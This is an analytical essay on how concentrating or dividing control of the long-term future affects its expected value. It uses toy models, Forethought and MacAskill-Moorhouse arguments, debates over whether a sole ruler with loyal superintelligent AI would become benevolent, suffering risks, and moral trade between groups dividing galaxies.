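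Fat tails don't favour a single controller over dividing resources equally on a linear view either. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would put resources to the best use and that all other uses are nearly worthless. Division guarantees a future worth about 0.0001, and a randomly chosen controller has a one in 10,000 chance of creating a future worth 1, so the expected value is about the same. If such people were ten times rarer, both the value of the divided future and the chance of choosing one of them would be a tenth as large.

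## How the number of controllers changes expected value

Fat tails made no difference in that last comparison because the value of the future was proportional to the share of resources in the right hands. It needn't be. Let s be the share of control that people with good values hold, and let f(s) be the value of the resulting future, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. If chance picks the controllers, having fewer of them makes s more variable but doesn't change its average. The effect on the expected value of the future depends on the shape of f:

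- If f is linear, concentrating control changes only the variance.
- If f is concave, concentrating control lowers the expected value.
- If f is convex, concentrating control raises it.

To see why, take four controllers with equal shares and leave out each one in turn, which gives four trios. The share s for all four is the average of the shares for the trios. If f is concave, the value at an average share is at least as high as the average of the values, so the four together do at least as well as the trios on average. Each trio is a random group of three, so four random controllers have at least as high an expected value as three. The same argument holds for groups of any size, and for correlated controllers as long as the smaller group is a random selection from the larger one. If f is convex, the inequality reverses.

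Sah and Stiglitz stated the general rule in their 1991 paper, with the number of good managers in place of s and an economy's output in place of f(s).

### One good controller or a majority

Suppose 10% of people have good values. The table gives the expected value of the future for five versions of f.

| Value of the future | 1 controller | 3 | 10 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if anyone in control has good values, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 1 |
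| Square root of s | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Equal to s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Square of s | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.019 | 0.01 |
| 1 if more than half have good values, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In the first row, ten controllers fail only if all ten lack good values, which has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or 0.35. In the last row, three controllers succeed if exactly two have good values (probability 0.027) or all three do (0.001).

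With a single controller, the expected value is 0.10 in every row. That person holds all the control, so s is either 0 or 1 and the shape of f in between doesn't matter. With very many controllers, s is almost exactly 0.10 and the future is worth f(0.10). One random ruler therefore has a higher expected value than control shared among everyone if 10% of the control in good hands achieves less than 10% of the possible value, and a lower one if it achieves more.

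This comparison can be more useful than asking whether f is concave or convex. Under majority rule, for example, f is neither, because it stays at 0 up to one half and then jumps to 1. A larger electorate therefore does better only if most people have good values.

The analysis so far holds f fixed while the number of controllers changes. A real reform may change both, and Sah and Stiglitz give an example in which only the change in f matters. Two managers screen projects, half of which would make a profit and half an equal loss. Good managers can partly tell profitable projects from unprofitable ones, while bad managers approve projects at random. A project needs both managers' approval in the centralised economy but only one's in the decentralised economy.

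Suppose both kinds of manager approve a fifth of the projects they see. Each good manager then adds four times as much profit in the decentralised economy, because in the centralised one the other manager vetoes most of the good manager's picks. If managers instead approve four fifths of projects, each good manager adds four times as much profit in the centralised economy, because in the decentralised one the other manager approves most of what the good manager rejects. In both economies, profit is proportional to the number of good managers, so the wider spread in their number doesn't affect average profit, and the difference comes entirely from the rule for approving projects.

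### An argument corrected in the comments

The rule entered the debate about the long-term future through an exchange on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) summarised their essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They warn that if only a few people hold power, the correct moral views are less likely to be represented among them, which makes a mostly-great future less likely.

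A commenter, OscarD, thought the conclusion was right but the reason might be wrong. A small random group is more likely to include nobody with the correct views, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of people who have them. The average share stays the same, so a smaller group "just increases the variance". For example, a guaranteed 1% of power in good hands gives the same average share as a one in ten chance of 10%. OscarD argued that the added variance is bad in expectation if 10% is less than ten times as good as 1%, and understood MacAskill to believe that it is, because people with different values can trade and compromise. MacAskill replied that this was what he and Moorhouse had meant.

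Moorhouse agreed too, but added two points. First, moral views with diminishing returns to good things tend to be more sensitive to bad things. The expected amount of bad could also grow with the number of controllers, much as the expected amount of good does. Suppose again that 10% of people have good values and that having at least one of them among the controllers adds 1 to the value of the future. If another 10% have terrible values and having at least one of them subtracts 1, the expected value is 0 for any number of controllers. If only 1% have terrible values, the expected value rises from 0.09 with one controller to about 0.71 with 25, then falls to 0.37 with a hundred and almost 0 with a thousand.

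Moorhouse's second point, which he said he hadn't thought through, favours larger groups. Each controller might gain more from trade when there are more people to trade with, even by the standards of a linear view.

### Rare people with the right values

The moral view used to judge the future can be linear in resources while f is still strongly concave, because f also depends on what everyone else wants. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* illustrates this with its toy model of rare people with excellent values, which it credits to MacAskill. There are three types of controller:

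- "Bodhisattvas", named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing societies. The model takes their values to be correct.
- "Rivals" want the same resources for something else, such as untouched wilderness or copies of themselves, and also value every additional galaxy equally.
- "Easygoers" might want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, but care little about the rest of the universe.

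After a period of rapid technological progress, an auction allocates the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the prices of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap, distant galaxies, which make up nearly all of the resources. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, with equal resources on average, the future is worth B/(B + R). If there are only easygoers, it is worth roughly 0.

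Let p be the proportion of bodhisattvas in the population, q the proportion of rivals and N the number of controllers, drawn at random. The chance that all N are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N. If at least one isn't, any given person who wants the distant galaxies is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so this is also the bodhisattvas' expected share. Therefore

expected value = p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

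In Forethought's example, p and q are both 1 in 10,000. The variances in the table follow from the same assumptions.

| Controllers | Expected value | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The variance is low with one random controller, who is almost certain to be an easygoer, making failure very predictable. Adding controllers at first raises the variance because it creates a real chance of success, so a lone ruler is not the riskiest choice. The variance falls only once there are enough controllers that both rare types are almost always present. Here, the case against concentrated control is its low expected value, which matters even to someone who doesn't mind risk.

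Additional controllers can multiply the expected value by at most 1/(p + q), which is 5,000 in this example. The gain can be this large because the easygoers leave so much for others to use. Without easygoers, p + q would be 1, f would be linear, and the number of controllers would not affect the expected value.

Rivals reduce the benefit of having more controllers. If rivals made up 1% of the population and bodhisattvas were still 1 in 10,000, the expected value would level off at about 0.01 after a few hundred controllers. If rivals made up 10%, it would level off at 0.001 after a few dozen. Forethought warns that easygoers might also become rivals if their wants grew with their wealth, or if technology let them benefit personally from vast resources.

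The model also depends on the auction. If the controllers instead held a single vote on how to use all the resources, one bodhisattva among 10,000 people would usually achieve nothing without persuading the others or bargaining with them.

### How rare they might be

Forethought estimates the proportion of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to use most of their resources to do what they believe is the most good. Of these, 10% to 50% might reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those who do might start with the right intuitions. The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four.

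Forethought has no separate estimate of how common rivals are, but thinks they may be about as common as the other type, because both must care about vast resources and distant places. If the two proportions are within a factor of about a thousand of each other, Forethought expects each tenfold increase in the number of controllers to add about the same amount of value ("logarithmic returns"), up to 100,000 or a million controllers.

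This pattern comes from uncertainty about p and q. When both are known, the expected value at first grows almost in proportion to N, then levels off. Suppose instead that p is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million, and that q always equals p. The expected value is 0.02 with one controller, 0.09 with ten, 0.17 with a hundred and 0.26 with a thousand. It keeps rising by about 0.08 with each tenfold increase, reaching 0.49 with a million. Each increase makes the group likely to include both bodhisattvas and rivals in one more of the six cases.

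The limit of 0.50 depends on the guess that rivals and bodhisattvas are equally common, and it is much higher than MacAskill's estimate for the future as a whole. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He raised this to 5–10% after considering how far people's values might converge and how far trade might make up for the remaining differences. For the model to level off at 0.05 to 0.10, rivals would have to be 9 to 19 times as common as bodhisattvas. But MacAskill's figure also accounts for things the model omits, such as threats, and bans on the most valuable uses of resources, so it isn't an estimate of how common rivals are.

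### One person who could destroy everything

The results change if a single controller could ruin the future for everyone. Forethought's examples include starting a wasteful race to claim space and triggering false vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would spread and destroy everything it reached. Some controllers might want such an outcome for its own sake, while others might risk it to extort concessions.

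Forethought adds a fourth type, "destroyers", whose presence reduces the value of the future to 0. If d is their proportion of the population, then

expected value = p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N].

The first term in the brackets is the chance that there are no destroyers. The second is the chance that everyone is an easygoer, in which case the future is also worth nothing.

With p and q still at 1 in 10,000 and destroyers at 1 in 100,000, the expected value peaks at 0.41 with about 15,000 controllers. It falls to 0.18 with 100,000 and to 0.00002 with a million, which is lower than with a single controller. The first few thousand people are worth adding because there is probably no bodhisattva yet, so a destroyer would have little to ruin. Adding more people after that brings the same risk but little further benefit.

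| Proportion of destroyers | Best number of controllers | Expected value at that number | Expected value with a million controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,500 | 0.19 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.41 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 1 million | 27,000 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 million | 38,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100 million | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

These rows cover the whole range Forethought considers, which it calls "a wild guess". The best number of controllers changes only ninefold while the proportion of destroyers changes ten-thousandfold. The loss from having too many controllers varies far more. If destroyers are as rare as 1 in 100 million, a million controllers do almost as well as 50,000. Averaging over its guesses for all the types, Forethought finds that adding controllers helps up to about 10,000 and does harm beyond that.

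However, according to the paper, one person is unlikely to have this power. It is most plausible if the controllers have spread out across space, so that a destroyer could act before the others noticed. But the controllers would probably foresee this danger, and they could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they could verify.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that lone destruction is possible, and that 1 in 100,000 controllers would be destroyers. The best number of controllers is then about 28,000, with an expected value of 0.49. Eight billion controllers would do only slightly worse, at 0.45, because they would lose everything only in the 10% of cases where lone destruction is possible. The risk therefore greatly lowers the expected value of very broad control only if lone destruction is fairly likely to be possible.

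### An estimate of the best number

Forethought concludes that the best number of controllers, judged only by the chance of a near-best future, is about 10,000 to 1,000,000. The estimate draws on these considerations:

| Consideration | Effect of adding controllers |
|---|---|
| Including people with the correct values | Beneficial up to about 1,000,000 |
| Funding moral public goods | Beneficial up to about 1,000,000 |
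| Arguing with equals who disagree | Mostly beneficial up to 10 to 100 |
| Having champions for rare values | Beneficial up to about 10,000 |
| Including people with the correct values, but also destroyers | Beneficial up to about 10,000, then harmful |

The second row covers things that many people value a little for moral reasons and might fund together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats these as a tentative reason to distribute power relatively widely.

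The next two rows are about improving the controllers' own values. A lone ruler may have only dependants and flatterers to talk to, so sharing control among a few dozen independent equals could help considerably if they spend time together. A champion is a controller who develops an uncommon moral view and persuades others to take it seriously. A champion could matter a great deal if the view includes something everyone else has missed, such as a kind of moral good that has nothing to do with consciousness.

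Champions become unnecessary if even one controller is a "superreflector", someone who uses superintelligent AI to work out the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, which is why it sets the limit at 10,000. It assumes that the other controllers would listen to the superreflector's findings.

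A million people are only about 0.01% of the world's population, but the estimate does not support excluding everyone else. Adding controllers beyond about a million does no harm in the first two rows, though it adds no value. Only the destroyers make a larger number worse, and Forethought gives them less weight than the benefits. It thinks the best number is probably above its range, partly because the models leave out unfairness, illegitimacy and bad selection. Forethought also assumes in its models that the correct moral view is linear, and thinks a view with diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

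Forethought warns that its figures are very sensitive to guesses about hard-to-estimate quantities, especially how many people would arrive at the correct values on reflection. The figures are also based on the assumption that the controllers are a random sample of living people, but a million people with similar backgrounds might hold fewer rare moral views than a much smaller random sample.

Forethought concludes that preventing a small group from seizing power with the help of AI matters more for expected value than preventing milder concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. In the three-type model with p and q at 1 in 10,000, reducing the number of controllers from eight billion to a million barely lowers the expected value, while reducing it to ten lowers the expected value from 0.50 to 0.001. Forethought also expects similarity among the controllers to be less of a problem if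 power gradually passes to the owners of capital than after a coup.

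## How good or bad a future under one controller could be

The calculations so far assumed that a controller's values are fixed. But someone who controlled the long-term future might have centuries to think and better advice than any ruler in history, and could end up wanting something very different. How much it matters who rules therefore depends partly on what values each possible ruler would reach after reflection.

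To bring about a near-best future, a sole controller must already have the right values or want to find out what they are. They must then reflect well enough to get the answer right, and use nearly all of their vast resources to pursue those values, mostly for the benefit of others. Based on Forethought's guesses about how common such people are, the chance that a randomly chosen controller would do all this is between one in a million and one in four.

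Wanting to find out what is best is different from having good intentions. Someone who helps the poor, believing that this is best, may carry on even after learning that something else would do more good, while someone who wants to do whatever is best would switch. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that few people today have the second attitude, and that most just want more of the things they like.

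### Where reflection would lead

The most optimistic view is that reflection would lead almost anyone to good values. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay held this view. It implies that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future under the right conditions. Sole control would then hardly be a gamble, because nearly every ruler would arrive at the same values.

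The view has some support. People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Superintelligent AI could settle those disputes and point out errors in reasoning. Attitudes to slavery, women and sexuality have also improved over the last few centuries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think present agreement is a poor guide to the future. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, so people with different ultimate goals can agree on wanting them. Once people have plenty of both, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, and a life designed for maximum bliss may look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People also conform for practical reasons. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to end polygamy,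 the church's president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People may also agree because they have barely begun to reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as partly a random walk from a shared starting point. Two people who walk in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after 10 metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. If each step is random, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them about ten times as far apart. If this picture is right, who rules matters more the longer people reflect, and few people would end up at a narrow target.

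Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance about such a future. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, and some groups, such as chickens, can't. A future society could design digital minds that never complain, however badly it treats them.

Their main argument covers both moral realism and antirealism. If there are objective moral facts, everyone might eventually discover them, but the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, a ruler who is happy with their current aims has a reason to avoid learning the truth. If moral beliefs don't automatically motivate people, a ruler could learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity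 but don't.

If there are no moral facts independent of what people want, what is right may depend on what each person would want after reflection. A ruler would then be more willing to act on the answer they reached, but different people would have little reason to reach the same one. Even two classical utilitarians would want the same future only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for example about how much weight to give intuition and simplicity. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, similarly asks whether all humans would have exactly the same values, even on reflection.

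In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) is more optimistic, without assuming moral realism. CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is roughly what someone would want if they knew more and had thought for much longer. Habryka expects most animals and current AI systems to end up with values very different from ours. But he thinks nearly all humans, including dictators, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways.

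MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible that humans would converge with each other but not with AIs or aliens. If the target is narrow, the preferences that humans share are too vague to single it out, so something outside human nature would have to lead people to it, and that would probably lead other minds to it too. But the two sides use different standards. Habryka compares the values Putin would hold after reflection with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, and a future can be far better than those and still fall well short of mostly-great. He thinks it important that many people's values are represented, and he doesn't argue for sole control over broad control.

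Even one person's reflection could lead to different results depending on the order of events. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a reply to Habryka, imagines Hitler gaining perfect knowledge and the power to change his own mind. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that he was wrong to blame the Jews and gives up his antisemitism. If he gains the power first, he makes his hatred permanent so that he can never lose it. If this is right, we couldn't predict how the future would turn out even if we knew who would rule.

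### Whether secure power would make a ruler better

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2026 that secure power would improve most people. He was considering a single person with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals.

Herd starts by claiming that most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that their circumstances strongly affect their behaviour and, over time, their character. He argues that past rulers were cruel mainly because of rivalry, scarcity and bad information. Many risked torture and death if they lost power, and their advisers had reason to lie. One of his examples is a regional party chief who assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production collapsed in later years.

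A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI would face none of these pressures. They could make everyone else richer than kings at almost no cost to themselves, and they would have centuries to hear criticism in safety. Herd expects most people to end up wanting freedom and wellbeing for others while keeping large resources for their own projects.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a horrible one at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain such power. He stresses that he is very unsure. He does not recommend sole control as an ideal, since his larger claim is that giving many people dangerously powerful AI would be worse.

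The historical evidence for his argument is thin. One of his main examples is late Russian serfdom, where he thinks landowners exploited people mostly for money and were rarely sadistic. He says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models.

Herd's opponent in a written debate on LessWrong drew the opposite lesson from history. Leopold II of Belgium was good to Belgians while being horrible to the Congolese, which suggests that cruelty depends on how much power a ruler has over people. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with unlimited resources would not need to take from anyone. The example doesn't show which explanation is right, because Leopold had both more power over the Congolese than over Belgians and more to gain from abusing them.

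Herd's opponent also argued that a ruler who didn't need people could become indifferent to them. The early United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it treated them terribly. Herd replied that the United States wanted their land. But a ruler who didn't need land could still prefer other company to that of existing people, and might create new creatures to favour over them. Even a ruler who meant well could impose an ideology on everyone.

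A commenter on the debate doubted that a comfortable ruler would improve. They argued that people often grow because something is wrong with their lives, and that a ruler with endless entertainment might never feel the need to. They imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for, and who faces challenges and matures only on request. The commenter thought such a child would be unlikely to become the best version of themselves, and saw no clear reason to expect better of an adult with unlimited power.

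The same commenter thought the result would depend on how the AI framed its advice. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions in the ruler's beliefs might lead the ruler towards utilitarianism, while another might tell the ruler, perhaps correctly, that they would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist.

Herd agreed that moral progress wasn't guaranteed, but said his case didn't require it, because a ruler who cares even slightly more about people's wellbeing than about making them suffer need only tell the AI to improve their lives. This makes the argument less vulnerable to the three-year-old example but also less ambitious, since goodwill might produce a pleasant world but would not identify the best use of billions of galaxies.

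A ruler's goodwill may also not extend to everyone. In the discussion *Alignment to Evil*, one participant argued that people can be very kind to those inside their moral circle and sadistic to those outside it. The outcome would then depend on whom the ruler includes, and it is hard to persuade people to include their enemies, of whom an authoritarian ruler probably has many. Another participant thought the circle could shrink as the ruler grew callous from treating people like dolls.

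Flatterers could cut a ruler off from honest criticism. Herd doesn't expect a superintelligent AI to flatter by accident, since good strategy requires distinguishing truth from wishful thinking. He thinks the ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember having asked. But Herd concedes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, which could lead a ruler to ask for a flattering AI or gather human flatterers.

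A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* judged about half of the hereditary rulers who had lived under little pressure to be fairly good, and said the rest put the interests of the nobles around them ahead of everyone else's. The commenter gave no list or method, and another commenter pointed out that stories of a just king deceived by his advisers are common whether or not they are true. Other examples suggest that secure power makes rulers worse. In a comment on Habryka's essay, Kaj Sotala wrote that Stalin and the Kim dynasty became far more brutal once nobody could check them. Herd could answer that even they were never safe from death or overthrow. No ruler has ever had the security Herd's thesis describes, so the thesis is hard to test.

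### How much harm the worst rulers could do

The earlier comparison of moral views put the worst feasible future at −1 on the linear view, as bad as the best feasible future is good. This assumes that a ruler could produce suffering and happiness equally efficiently. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that ultra-efficient computers designed to maximize pleasure would be as energy-efficient as those designed to maximize pain. Knutsson replies that this leaves out the cost and difficulty of making the computers and their software, which may be lower for pain.

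Efficiency is only part of the question, because equally intense pleasure and pain might not matter equally. One argument that they do is that, although evolution made pain stronger than pleasure in animals, the best possible pleasure should be as intense as the worst possible suffering and therefore count as much. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* disputes this argument.

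Suppose a unit of resources spent on suffering does k times as much harm as the same unit spent on happiness does good. If a ruler spends a share h on suffering and the rest on happiness, the value of the future is proportional to (1 − h) − kh, which is negative once h exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k = 1, the ruler would have to spend more than half on suffering to make the future worse than extinction. With k = 10, about 9% would be enough, and with k = 1,000, 0.1% would. If k is large, a ruler who treated almost everyone well could still create a terrible future by being cruel to a few.

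Habryka doubts that a ruler's cruelty would reach a cosmic scale. A ruler who hated a thousand people could torture all of them on one planet while the rest of the universe flourished. Far fewer rulers would create trillions of copies of an enemy to torture. He also thinks suffering is unlikely to arise as a by-product. For example, the most efficient way to produce meat is an industrial process that grows muscle and fat without a sentient cow.

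Several commenters disagreed, arguing that some people enjoy dominating others and would cause suffering on purpose, not as a by-product. Someone who enjoyed torture might also want endless new varieties of it, much as other people want new art. Sotala argued that hatred can be compulsive, and that if no amount of pain inflicted on one enemy is enough, the only way to hurt them more is to make more copies of them. Habryka replied that people who thought clearly about such an urge would probably want to be rid of it.

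Nobody in these discussions had good evidence about how common sadistic values are. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* gives a "very rough estimate" that 5–50% of people would still value suffering for its own sake after reflection. A commenter on it guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but put the risk at up to 10% for a ruler because such people seek power. Habryka gave Putin about a 3% chance of having an active preference for torture.

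Some people might want others to suffer on principle. *David Althaus's Shortform* describes a pilot survey in which 22% of religious participants agreed, at least tentatively, that people should create a hell for sinners if none exists. *Alignment to Evil* cites another survey in which about a tenth of people wanted to create a hell. A commenter noticed that this figure was the same in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and suspected that respondents were giving the most outrageous answer for fun. Even sincere answers are weak evidence of what people would do if they had the power to create a hell.

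Habryka expects most fanatical beliefs to collapse once a ruler knows all the facts. But a ruler who stops believing in God could keep a taste for punishment that the belief first justified. Althaus worries about fanaticism and malevolent traits such as sadism because both can lead people to see harm as good and can persist after reflection. Fanatics might use AI to "align reality with their beliefs, rather than vice versa".

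Neglect would usually do less damage. A wholly selfish ruler might keep a small court, live as long as possible and leave everything else unused. On the linear view, that future would have a value close to 0, or possibly slightly below 0 if the court lived in fear. Althaus is fairly hopeful about selfish rulers, since most people care a little about others and technology should make it easier to be kind. But technology can also make cruelty more profitable, as it did in factory farming. If the cheapest way to run an economy involved digital workers who suffered, a selfish ruler might allow that suffering on an enormous scale.

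Honest mistakes have the widest range of consequences. A ruler who believed that death gives life meaning might make everyone mortal again, and many people would still find that future worth having. A ruler who decided that all life is suffering might painlessly end it, leaving a future with a value of 0. If a kind ruler wrongly believed that digital minds couldn't feel, and created vast numbers of them to serve everyone else, the result could be as bad as deliberate cruelty. Good intentions protect against this only if the ruler keeps checking their beliefs and can still change course.

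People who seize power may be worse than average, though Forethought notes that a ruler who already had everything would have less practical reason to harm others.

### Rulers who want little

Premise 2 of the high-variance argument is that a future under one ruler can be extremely good or extremely bad. It could also be mediocre. A decent ruler might care deeply about people on Earth, end poverty and disease, and do nothing with the rest of the universe. In a comment on Habryka's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that Putin would reflect on his values and suggested that Putin might never send probes to settle space.

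Habryka answered that an intelligent ruler with centuries to live would have to work hard to avoid changing. He also expects most people to want children who have children of their own, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe. But a full universe isn't necessarily a near-best one, and a ruler can become much more intelligent without questioning their values.

Herd thinks a lasting mediocre future is unlikely. He finds it hard to imagine a ruler who fills the universe with suburbs, or leaves it empty, and never thinks of anything better. The commenter who described the three-year-old compared him to a Christian who can't imagine anyone living without God and never wanting to try worship. A future that seems dull to Herd might suit the ruler perfectly.

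A future under one ruler might also be better than mediocre because selfish wants are usually easy to satisfy. Once a ruler has every comfort, they could spend most of the remaining resources on doing good, even if they only weakly want to. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the remainder will go to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, but point out that these need not be altruistic. A ruler might want ever more copies of themselves, galaxies as collector's items, or shrines to themselves.

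Today's very rich don't give away most of what they can spare. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give roughly $50 billion a year to philanthropy, about 6% of that income. But billionaires have rivals to impress, so a sole ruler, who would have none, might behave differently.

Whether a mediocre ruler's gamble succeeds depends on the moral view used to judge the outcome. Herd calls a future good if the people living in it, and thoughtful people today, would broadly approve of it. A common-sense utopia would easily pass this test. The table uses both ends of Herd's range for very bad outcomes. It treats every very bad outcome as the worst feasible future and every other outcome as a common-sense utopia, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values.

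| Moral view | Expected value with a 1% chance of a very bad outcome | With a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Bounded above only | −99.2 | −999.3 |

These figures are more pessimistic than Herd's own forecast, since he gives near-best outcomes a substantial chance and a very bad ruler might devote few resources to causing suffering. On the linear view, the expected value turns positive if at least about 1% of the good outcomes are near-best in the first column, or about 11% in the second. On the view with no lower bound, it would not turn positive even if all the good outcomes were near-best, because those are worth hardly more than a common-sense utopia.

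If the ruler were chosen at random, extremely good and extremely bad futures could also both be rare. In the earlier model of bodhisattvas and rivals, almost every possible ruler is an easygoer, who has little interest in anything beyond the Milky Way.

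## How groups with different values can trade and compromise

A sole ruler who cared only about the Milky Way might leave billions of other galaxies unused, even if someone else wanted them very much. If the two shared control, they could make a deal that gave each nearly everything they wanted. Deals like this are the main reason to think shared control could achieve far more than the average of what each controller would achieve alone.

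In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives an everyday example. Victoria is a vegetarian because farm animals suffer, and her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it hard to give up meat. Without either changing their moral views, they agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and the poor receive several hundred dollars a year because Paul changed his diet.

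Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If two charities swap a car for a website design, that doesn't qualify, even if both think the swap makes the world better, because it depends on their different needs. Moral trade is "pure" if both parties see the result as morally better, and "mixed" otherwise, as when one person pays another to stop eating meat.

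Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each sees the original donations as a net gain of $500 for their cause. They should still agree to the trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

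### Baselines and trust

A trade has to be better for both parties than what would happen without it. Sometimes no single option is better for both. Suppose two people could achieve much more by spending an afternoon together on one project, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's. They could flip a coin to choose the project. Or the person whose project they choose could redirect some charitable donations to the other's favourite cause. Ord finds that these side payments usually work better than the coin.

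People can also manipulate the baseline. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Victoria therefore has to trust both that Paul is keeping to the agreement and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Receipts, or a deposit he would lose by cheating, can help with the first. Ord thinks contract law can't help with the second, since even Paul may not know what he would have done.

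Some moral views make people easier to trust than others. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise will keep a bargain that nobody enforces. Most forms of consequentialism, which judge acts by their results, imply that a person should break the bargain once the other side has delivered, if they can do so without penalty or damage to their reputation.

Markets for moral trade have had a mixed record. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped Ralph Nader supporters in swing states swap votes with Al Gore supporters in safe states. A federal appeals court later ruled in favour of such swaps. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donors and send their money to charity instead of to campaigns, but it closed before making any swaps, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

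MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to remove many of these obstacles by making contracts impossible to break and very easy to negotiate. That would prevent cheating, but we still might not know what people would have done without a contract, so a group could pretend to want something in order to be paid for giving it up.

### Dividing the galaxies

In the main cosmic example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians fill all the other reachable galaxies with as much wellbeing as they can. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards.

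An example with invented numbers shows where the gain from trade comes from. Suppose 99% of people have common-sense values, and the Milky Way can provide 99.9% of what they want, with the rest of the universe providing the other 0.1%. The remaining 1% of people are utilitarians who value every galaxy equally, so the Milky Way hardly matters to them. For simplicity, assume neither group values what the other does with its share.

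| Arrangement | Value to the majority | Value to the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone controls an equal share of every galaxy | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| One random ruler (expected value) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Individuals trade in a market | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| The two groups bargain as blocs | 0.9999 | 0.11 |

In the market, the price of the Milky Way settles at 99 times that of all the other galaxies combined. At that price, the utilitarians' 1% of the Milky Way is worth as much as the majority's 99% of the rest, so the two groups swap. The majority is willing to pay this price because it values the Milky Way 999 times as much as everything else.

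The last row uses Nash bargaining weighted by population, with equal shares if the groups don't agree. The majority now keeps about 89% of the distant galaxies, although it barely wants them, because it can hold out for them as a bloc. The utilitarians still get eleven times as much as they would without a deal. Trade improves on the average in both cases, but whether a minority gets a tenth of what it wants or nearly all of it depends on how the parties negotiate. If a majority vote decided everything, the utilitarians would own no part of the Milky Way, so they would have nothing to sell.

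Differences other than location could also make trade possible. According to Forethought, some groups might want habitable planets while others want beautiful regions of space, and impatient groups could trade with patient ones. If nobody knows for certain whether aliens have already settled some distant galaxies, people who mind risk less could take more of the claims to such galaxies.

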